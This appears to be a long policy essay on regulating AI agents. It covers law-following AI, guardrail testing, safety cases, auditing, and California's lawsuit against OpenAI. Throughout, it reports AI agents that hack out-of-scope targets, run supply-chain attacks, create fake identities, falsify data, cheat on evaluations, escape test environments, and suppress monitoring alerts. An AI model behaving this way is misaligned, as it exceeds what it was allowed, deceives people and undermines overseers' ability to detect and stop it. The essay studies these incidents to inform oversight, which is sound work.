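A shutdown depends on somebody noticing what an agent is doing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent itself should refuse to break the law, even when its user tells it to or would benefit.

O'Keefe and colleagues begin by pointing out that developers want agents that do what their users want, but a perfectly loyal agent might commit fraud for its user. They call a loyal agent with no regard for the law an "AI henchman". It would not break every law it could, because getting caught would hurt its user. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit. It would obey a law only while the expected penalty outweighed the gain from breaking it.

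Most human employees have some respect for the law as well as a fear of punishment. An accountant may refuse to falsify the books even if nobody would ever find out. If companies replaced accountants with AI agents that obeyed illegal orders, they would lose that resistance, and some customers would prefer such agents. Making users pay for the harm their agents cause helps, but it deters a user only when a victim can discover the wrong and win in court.

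O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their proposal is strongest where AI agents exercise government power. Courts often can't hold officials or the state liable for unlawful acts, so one of the main protections against tyranny is that soldiers, police officers and clerks may refuse illegal orders. That protection would disappear if AI henchmen replaced them. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when their proposal justifies a legal requirement outside government.

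The proposal would have been unrealistic when programmers had to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant law, follow changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Their priority would be the core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring other people, rather than literally every law.

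#### Duties without personhood

An AI agent owns nothing and cannot go to prison, so it isn't obvious how a legal duty could bind it. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish a legal *actor*, which has duties, from a legal *person*, which also has rights. In their view, an agent that can understand a law and try to comply with it can be a legal actor even if it has no rights. They argue that this does not require treating software as human. The law has created new kinds of actor before, such as companies.

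The agent would have a duty not to do certain things, and people would have a second duty to design agents that comply. If the law barred agents from using another person's password without permission, the developer of the invoice agent described earlier would have to build it to stop when the only way to approve a payment was with the manager's password.

The first duty is necessary even if people bear the consequences, because existing law directs its commands at human beings. When an agent chooses a harmful step that nobody requested, there may be no illegal act for anyone to have prevented, because no human did anything wrong. A duty on the agent fills that gap. It also follows ordinary agency law, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) identifies as the foundation of the proposal. A driver who dumps chemicals in a river on his boss's orders has broken the law himself. That gives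 him a reason to refuse and stops the boss from profiting by delegating the illegal work.

*Law-Following AI* suggests enforcing the duty through fines and compensation in many settings. In the most sensitive settings, especially government, anyone wanting to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Other possibilities include rules that nullify a lawless agent's actions and technical measures that keep such agents off large computing systems.

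European rules already contain a weaker version of the idea. The EU code of practice lists "lawlessness" among the behavioural tendencies ("model propensities") that developers consider when they look for systemic risks. The term roughly means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. A developer that signs the code therefore has a reason to examine whether its model tends to break the law, but the code does not put a duty on the model or require it to refuse every illegal act.

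The July incidents suggest that ignorance of the rules would not be the main obstacle, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was wrong. Law-following AI needs agents that are strongly motivated to obey the law, and developers have not shown that they can reliably build such agents.

#### Vague laws and too many refusals

Many laws use words such as "reasonable" or "fair", and lawyers disagree about what those words require. An agent that refused whenever an action might be illegal would therefore be almost useless. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk, but somebody would have to decide how much.

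Even an accurate agent could refuse too often, because most tasks are lawful. Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks, of which 100 would break the law. If the agent refuses 99% of the unlawful tasks and 1% of the lawful ones, it would stop 99 violations and 999 lawful tasks, or about ten wrong refusals for each right one. Customers would soon look for an agent that refuses less often. Limiting the duty to clear and serious offences, such as breaking into a computer, would reduce the problem, because few ordinary tasks resemble them.

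Some offences also depend on a mental state, which again raises the difficulty of defining intent for a machine. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises this objection and adds that laws written for people may permit acts that are harmless when a person does them but damaging when an AI system does them at great speed or scale. One person who files a groundless complaint with a planning office is a nuisance, but a million AI agents could close the office by each filing a complaint, even if they all obeyed the law.

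#### Unjust laws and conflicting ones

If a government makes it a crime to criticise the president, a law-following agent might refuse to help a journalist write an article. Human clerks and printers have sometimes broken such laws, but agents built to obey would not. O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their case on the legitimacy of democratically enacted law, an argument that is weak in a dictatorship. In a country with a working constitution, their proposal gives some protection, because an agent bound by constitutional law would refuse an official's order to violate citizens' rights. Letting agents decide for themselves which laws are unjust also has a drawback, because they would be applying values chosen by an unelected developer.

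Laws also conflict across borders. An American court may order a company to hand over emails stored in Ireland while European data protection law restricts the transfer, so an agent managing the archive could break one law by acting and the other by refusing. The best it could do is stop and ask a person. Such conflicts would be common for agents that deal with people in a dozen countries in an hour. A legislature could avoid most of them by starting with offences that almost every country recognises, such as theft, fraud and breaking into computers. These offences would still cover much of the worst conduct of July 2026.

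A more basic objection is that few laws are worth having AI systems follow. A critic argued this in a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier statement of the idea, and added that a system that respects human preferences will comply with obviously good laws anyway. The reply was that the proposal had only ever meant a defined set of laws. The critic's point about preferences also seems too optimistic when the user wants to commit a crime. The system would need to weigh the victim's preferences too, and legislatures have already decided many of those conflicts through criminal law.

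The laboratory's model blocks the rescue alert in three runs out of 1,000. A law-following warehouse agent would never block it, but no training method guarantees a failure rate of zero, so a regulator would still have to decide what rate counts as following the law.

### Do not build superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think some AI systems will be impossible to control, whatever duties their developers have. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The Associated Press reported that Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI development should be treated as a national emergency.

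The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or one capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

Both definitions would be hard to apply. Current models outperform most people at some mental work but do worse at some tasks that people find easy, so whether a model meets the first definition depends on which tasks and which people the department chooses. The second definition describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. A developer may also be unable to tell before training whether a model will meet either definition. The department would therefore probably need to limit something it could measure in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training, which would also stop some models that people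 could control.

California's November report proposes a narrower restriction than a ban on superintelligence. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. An inspector could more easily check how much computing power a company devotes to automated AI research than predict whether its next model will be superintelligent. But a company under the cap might still reach superintelligence with human researchers.

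A ban makes most sense if the other duties would fail for systems far more capable than today's. A verifier might not be able to test a system that always recognises when it is being tested, and a shutdown order is useless against a system that can prevent its own shutdown. If those duties can keep working as models improve, a permanent ban would give up medical and scientific benefits for little extra safety.

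The ban would do little to prevent the kind of harm that has already occurred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent in any ordinary sense, and neither is the model that blocks rescue alerts. The pause might delay that model if it counted as advanced development, but after the pause ended, the permanent ban would not stop the laboratory from releasing it with the fault unfixed.

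## Testing whether a guardrail works

The laboratory whose warehouse model blocked three rescue alerts in 1,000 simulated emergencies retrains the model and wants to release it. A court can examine what went wrong after an accident, but a regulator trying to prevent one has to judge whether the retraining worked using evidence that the developer and outside testers can produce beforehand.

### What a developer can show

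The most direct evidence of whether a guardrail works comes from a harmful-action test. Testers give the model a job in which a harmful step would help, run it many times and count how often the model takes that step. OpenAI built such a test after the attack on Hugging Face and reported the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its flagship model in September. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits service in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

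Testers can measure a guardrail by running the same test with and without it. OpenAI did this in simulated office work with a written policy on when an agent must stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, from 18.8% to 8.0%. The rate for another model, Astra, only fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. A regulator therefore couldn't approve the policy once and assume that it works equally well for every model.

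Monitoring records cover real use, which a test can only imitate. OpenAI says it monitors all use of Astra with tools, and that inside the company the system alerts staff who can stop a task. But a log contains only what the monitor caught, so a regulator also needs to know the share of violations it catches. A developer can estimate this catch rate by planting violations. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted violations and then flags 40 real ones in a month, the true number is probably closer to 50. That assumes real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, so a developer who plants obvious violations will overestimate the catch rate. AISI has a team that attacks AI companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses. Developers also need to measure the catch rate again for each model, since OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

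A developer can hold a drill to show that shutdown works. It starts agents everywhere the model runs, gives the shutdown order, and measures the time until the last agent has stopped and its passwords no longer work. Some agents should be in the middle of long tasks, because a control that halts an idle agent may fail on a busy one. A drill is probably the easiest of these demonstrations to write into law, because officials can watch it.

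#### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together in a reasoned case for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use. As AISI defines it, the argument covers one specific setting, which can be a training run as well as a product in use. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The warehouse laboratory's argument might have three steps:

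1. The retrained model blocks at most one rescue alert in 1,000, according to tests.
2. A separate alarm, which the agent can't control, still gets through in 99% of the cases where the agent blocks an alert, according to an inspection and trials.
3. At most one alert in 100,000 therefore goes unheard. With 2,000 alerts a year, that is one every 50 years.

The third step multiplies two failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If the agent also schedules maintenance, it might keep postponing the alarm's repair because the repair would stop the conveyor line, and both protections would then fail together. A reviewer might notice this by reading the whole argument, but not from the test scores alone. The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and may leave out dangers it hasn't thought of or would rather not discuss.

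The simplest safety case is that a model lacks the skill to do the harm. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking, but developers can no longer make it for the strongest models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with OpenAI's safeguards off. A developer of such a model has to argue instead that the model will not use its skill to do harm, or that other guardrails will stop it, and both are harder to show.

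### What a clean record proves

Suppose the retrained warehouse model gets through 3,000 simulated emergencies without blocking an alert. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 runs the bound is 0.1%, so the clean record is compatible with 1,000 failures in a million similar uses. At 2,000 alerts a year, the warehouse agents could still block two, compared with six before the retraining.

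| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rows for 20,000 and 54,218 runs match real tests of Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task, explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and got no flags at the highest severity level, which it reserves for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. Both tests are large by current standards, but neither can rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

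Testing for much rarer failures quickly becomes expensive. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's simulated network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Three million runs at that price would cost about $504 million. Short tasks cost far less, but legislators are worried about agents that work for hours.

A regulator would also have to set rules for which test runs count. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%, so a developer has an incentive to dismiss a single failure as a fluke and start again. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 3,000 runs, but just over a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 batches. Developers should therefore have to report every batch. The regulator would also have to choose a confidence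 level. Raising it from 95% to 99% for the same 0.1% limit would require about 4,600 runs without a failure.

The runs may also be less independent than they look. If the laboratory wrote 30 emergencies and ran each 100 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing in the same emergency, the laboratory has effectively tested 30 situations rather than 3,000. In that case, the upper bound on the share of situations in which the model fails is about 10%.

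### When the test differs from use

The bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose all 3,000 test emergencies took place on ordinary working days, when the model never blocks an alert. Suppose also that in real warehouses, one alert in 100 comes while the agent is clearing a holiday backlog, and that under that pressure it blocks one in five. The real failure rate would then be 0.2%, twice the bound, and the agents would block about four alerts a year. The laboratory would not find the problem even if it tested a million more emergencies set on ordinary days.

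Testers can reduce this problem by taking their cases from real use, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. For each task, the company kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce the next turn. It then gave another model pairs of transcripts, one original and one replayed, and asked it to pick out the original. That model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The replays were therefore fairly realistic, but OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from its customers' work. Old tasks also can't include uses that nobody has tried yet, which is one reason to keep testing after release. Leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, according to the Associated Press.

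#### The September 2026 simulations

A test of Astra by the British institute AISI shows how much the choice of conditions can matter. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) describes a test based on recent incidents in which agents had attacked real targets outside their assignments. AISI gave models a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated all the network's responses, so the agents could not reach anything real. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

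A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

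OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two newer models the other way round.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planted answers | Attacking the off-limits service | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated office work, without the approval policy | An unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | A serious flag from the monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |
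| AISI's simulations | Completing an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The planted answers and AISI's simulations both measure whether an agent stuck on a hacking task will attack something outside the task, but they rank the models' safety in opposite order. Differences in skill may partly explain this, because AISI's figures count only completed attacks, and a better hacker completes more of them. If a law let developers choose which test to report, OpenAI could report the zero from its own test and leave out AISI's 29.2%. OpenAI did publish AISI's early findings in its system card, where it also acknowledges that a zero on its own test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

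In the early findings, Astra's behavior also depended heavily on the instructions. When they did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. (The later 29.2% may come from a different set of simulations, so the two figures don't show a trend.) When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs. A clearer instruction was therefore an easy and effective guardrail in this test, but two failures in 500 runs are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%, or 13,000 in a million.

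Another guardrail, having the agent ask for permission, worked badly. Astra often asked before an attack, as it should, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A developer who relies on an agent to stop and ask must also show that a person will answer.

AISI chose difficult conditions and removed the filters, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks people when customers use it. If the filters stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks, the rate under the same conditions would be about 0.3%. Regulators need figures for both the model alone and the complete product, because filters can fail or a customer may get permission to run without them. Any result from a simulation is also uncertain, because models may behave differently when they recognise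 a test and their written reasoning doesn't reliably show why they act. AISI adds that tests modelled on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure, and that how to find those is an open technical question.

### Who checks the evidence

Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model, and outside testers depend on that company for access. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, including two with extensive access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. It lacked that access for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for one comparison. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time. A law could give auditors a right to the unreleased model, its logs and a minimum testing period, so they would not have to negotiate for them.

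Auditors also need considerable skill. Security experts helped AISI build its simulated company network, but Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the mistake. A less capable auditor might have missed it and reported the wrong result.

An auditor also needs to check how a model got its score. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, by taking steps that were out of scope or explicitly prohibited. An auditor who recorded only whether the model solved the task would overstate its skill and miss the forbidden step, which may be the more important finding.

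METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided the access and tokens (the metered units of model use) that its evaluations need. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Since METR takes no fees for this work, the pressure he described can't come only from money. METR recently evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and both kinds of work are hard to do without the developer's cooperation.

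California's November report contains two remedies, revocable licences and assignment of auditors by the state. Licensing deals mostly with auditors' skill. It also discourages them from being too lenient, provided that the state checks some of their work, because they could lose their licences. Assignment deals more directly with the soft pressure to be lenient, because a company could no longer punish a critical auditor by hiring someone else the next year.

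Some evidence for assigning auditors comes from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Economists including Esther Duflo ran a trial that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors re-check some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those chosen by factories, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The re-checks may explain part of the improvement, so a government that only assigned auditors might see less benefit.

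Frontier AI is also a smaller field. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model, random assignment will keep sending the same few people to the same few companies. An assigned auditor would also still need the company's help to get into its systems, so much of the pressure would remain unless auditors had a legal right of access.

### Behaviour and disposition

A system that passes a test has behaved well in the observed runs, but it may still behave badly in situations nobody has tested. It may have passed only because the test never gave it an opportunity to do harm.

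In Apollo's research task, Astra falsified no labels in the 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. In 10,000 runs without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17. These results are good evidence of how Astra behaves with those two prompts, but they don't establish whether it is honest in general, since another prompt could produce a different rate.

A law can require proof of how a model behaves over a stated number of runs, with a maximum number of failures, in conditions that the regulator chooses and partly keeps secret. It can't sensibly require proof of the model's disposition, because nobody knows how to provide it. If a regulator applied such a requirement literally, it couldn't approve any model, and if it didn't, developers would sign a declaration that meant very little. The law could still require developers to look for evidence of disposition,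 including the replays and records that bear on intent, and to report what they find.

Governments can also require guardrails that work however the model behaves. After studying its own July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm even if models behave unexpectedly. Under the same principle, the warehouse's rescue alerts would run on a circuit that the agent can't control, and an inspector could check that circuit without running the model.

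OpenAI, by contrast, regards the alignment of the model itself as the main protection against this kind of harm in products it releases widely, and says there is no substitute for it. This is a fair point about general-purpose agents. A warehouse has a known set of alarms to protect, but an agent with open internet access can reach systems that its developer has never heard of and can't secure in advance. Even a strict testing law for those agents would depend partly on the model's alignment, which nobody can yet prove.

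## Enforcing a requirement

Tests will miss some failures, so a government also needs a way to respond when a guardrail fails. California is trying to do this with two laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under those laws over the attack on Hugging Face and a series of other incidents. He has already run into problems that anyone enforcing a new requirement would also face.

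### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. He alleges that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out of its experiments, while assuring the public that those experiments are strictly controlled. He also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

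The other incidents involve the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Bonta uses them to argue that the July attack was part of a pattern.

One of his two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent under this law, the state only has to show that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone meant to deceive. If a company advertises that its staff watch every test around the clock, and nobody works at night, the advertisement is misleading regardless of what an agent does.

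The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. The court could look at how OpenAI runs its test environment without deciding whether the agents intended anything, just as it would look at how an owner runs a fireworks factory that keeps catching fire.

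What the company knew may still matter. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous would help him meet a similar test. Knowledge could also matter to the unfair competition claim if he relies on computer crime law to show that a practice was unlawful. California's main computer crime statute punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission, and OpenAI could reply that none of its staff knew about the break-in while it was happening.

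The nuisance claim is probably the less certain of the two. Courts have disagreed about how far this old doctrine extends, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. Bonta can answer that his claim concerns a dangerous activity, which is closer to traditional nuisance cases than the sale of a product is.

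He wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would be hard to calculate because an internal test produces no direct income. The injunction could matter most, because a judge could set guardrails for OpenAI by ordering it to isolate its test environments and monitor them properly, though they would apply only to that company.

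OpenAI mainly argues that the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI, which is a good argument for a statute that binds every developer. It is a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI made misleading promises, because a company is responsible for its own promises whatever its rivals do.

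No court has ruled on either claim, and OpenAI's public response so far consists of press statements. The allegations remain unproven.

### Finding out what happened

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, so the public didn't know about at least 53, or about two thirds. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that 80 is also more than outside researchers have found.

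This doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 cyberattacks, since an agent that reached a website it was supposed to stay away from might count as a loss of control even if it did nothing there. The state can't yet tell the trivial cases from the serious ones because, it says, OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all of them. Bonta's office sent subpoenas and says it received little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

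#### Reporting deadlines

A duty to report incidents is meant to spare investigators this kind of dispute. The deadlines vary a great deal.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| California's November proposal | 48 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

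None of these deadlines would have made much difference to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI connected the attack with its own test on 20 July. If the deadlines ran from then, a report would have been due on 22 July under the 48-hour rule, on 23 July under New York's and on 4 August under California's. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, ahead of all three. The delay came earlier, in the week after Hugging Face cut off the agents, when OpenAI didn't know they were its own.

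A deadline that runs from discovery therefore does little about a company that fails to notice a problem, and may even reward it for not looking. Legislators could require adequate monitoring as a separate duty, or start the deadline when a competent developer would have noticed. Neither would fully solve the problem. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer with such agents might keep good records and still have gaps in them.

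The reporting threshold probably matters more than the deadline, since SB 53's threshold is so high that many of the 53 undisclosed incidents may not have met it. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to a range of loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters. A lower threshold would bring in more reports of minor incidents, but officials can sort through those more easily than they can discover unreported incidents.

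Short deadlines also lead to mistakes. Anthropic took two months to revise its explanation of its own break-ins, and a company with 48 hours to report would often have to guess the cause. A sensible rule would require a brief notice within two or three days and a fuller account once the company has replayed the incident.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about incidents that their company hasn't reported. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns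 inside the company.

The protection depends on both the employee's job and the severity of the harm. An engineer who maintains test computers may be the first person to see that an agent has reached the internet, but assessing risk may not be part of her job, and the incident may fall far short of a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had broken some law, but she would have to work out whether it had before taking the risk of reporting. The November report's plan would extend protection to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 doesn't cover. A simpler protection would cover anyone who reports a loss of control, whatever their job and however small the harm.

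### How much a violation costs

The penalties in the main laws and bills differ by several orders of magnitude. The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act come from a report by Asianet Newsable.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
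| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU penalty would be $600 million. To owe as much under the American rules, it would have to defy a shutdown order for 30 days or commit 600 violations of SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, with two defendants as in the OpenAI case, reaching that amount would take 120,000 violations.

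That last number is less absurd than it looks, because the law doesn't say what counts as a single violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its business arm, so each violation could cost them $5,000 in total. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, and each action could be counted as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
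|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each incident OpenAI had publicly reported | 27 | $135,000 |
| Each loss of control it admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

OpenAI would presumably argue for a number near the top of the table. It could say that it made one decision about how to set up a test, and that the agents' later actions followed from it. The state could count misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. If a judge counted OpenAI's safety promises by the number of people they reached, the total could be far higher than anything in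 the table.

A developer has little basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention when nobody can predict the penalty within a factor of 10,000. The fixed sums in SB 53 are clearer but may be too small. Suppose a laboratory could prevent ten losses of control a year by spending $20 million on properly isolated test computers. If a third of such incidents are discovered and each of those brings a $1 million fine, the laboratory would pay about $3.3 million a year on average if it did nothing. The computers would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $6 million per discovered incident. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of doing nothing, but only when incidents are discovered.

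Better detection would allow smaller fines. If all ten incidents were detected, a fine above $2 million for each would be enough. A legislature might therefore do better to punish concealment severely than to raise the fine for the incident itself, because developers that expect a heavy fine for each loss of control they report have a reason to report fewer.

### Court orders and fast agents

The agents took 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, or two or three a minute. Bonta sued more than four months later. Even if Hugging Face had known at once whom to blame and a judge had granted an emergency order within a day, the agents could have taken another 3,000 actions by then.

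Another episode in the complaint shows that detecting an escaped agent quickly isn't enough to stop it. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. At the July rate, an agent could take about 300 actions in that time.

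Courts can still be useful if they act before an incident. A judge who found against OpenAI could order the company to make every serious alert pause the run until a person has looked at it. A statute could impose the same duty on all developers, with a maximum time between the alert and the pause. Developers may object that false alarms would interrupt expensive work, but a pause costs much less than a shutdown, and frequent false alarms give the company a reason to improve its monitor.

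An order also needs a penalty. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A large developer would hardly notice that sum. The real pressure would come from contempt, since judges can hold a company in contempt and executives who ignored an order could in principle go to jail. The Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day would make the cost of defying an order much clearer.

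### Foreign developers and open weights

OpenAI is easy to sue in California because its headquarters, staff and money are there. A developer in Shanghai or Paris may have none of these in the state. An American court can usually hear a case against a foreign company only if it has sufficient ties to the place where the harm occurred, and an agent that happens to attack a Californian server might not create those ties. Even if a government wins, it may be unable to collect from a company whose money is abroad.

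Courts are generally more willing to enforce another country's awards of compensation than its fines. If a Canadian court awarded British Columbia damages in its suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a California court could usually enforce the award against OpenAI's assets. California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and other penalties, so a Canadian regulator's fine would be much harder to collect. A government that wants foreign developers to follow its rules therefore needs something it can withhold, most obviously access to its market.

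The EU's AI Act takes this approach. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, and most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that wants European customers has to deal with the regulator, but other companies can ignore the regulator even though their agents can still reach European computers.

Requirements are even harder to enforce for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because ordering or fining the developer doesn't affect the copies people have already made. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, often cheaply. A fine may still discourage the developer from publishing its next model.

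How much this weakens a law depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. If the gap stays that short, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January could be available for anyone to download by April, long before a lawsuit over the closed model reached trial. Strict rules for closed models would then mainly give hospitals, banks and software maintainers time to repair their defences.

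That time has some value, and some enforcement against open models is still possible. The largest ones need expensive chips, so anyone who wanted to run 700 agents at once would probably have to rent computers from a cloud company. A law could require cloud companies to cut off a customer whose agents were attacking others, much as internet providers already disconnect customers who send spam. It could also make a business responsible for an open-weight agent it deploys. Neither rule would stop a patient criminal with his own hardware. The best chance to prevent such misuse comes before the developer publishes the weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

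### Who enforces the rules

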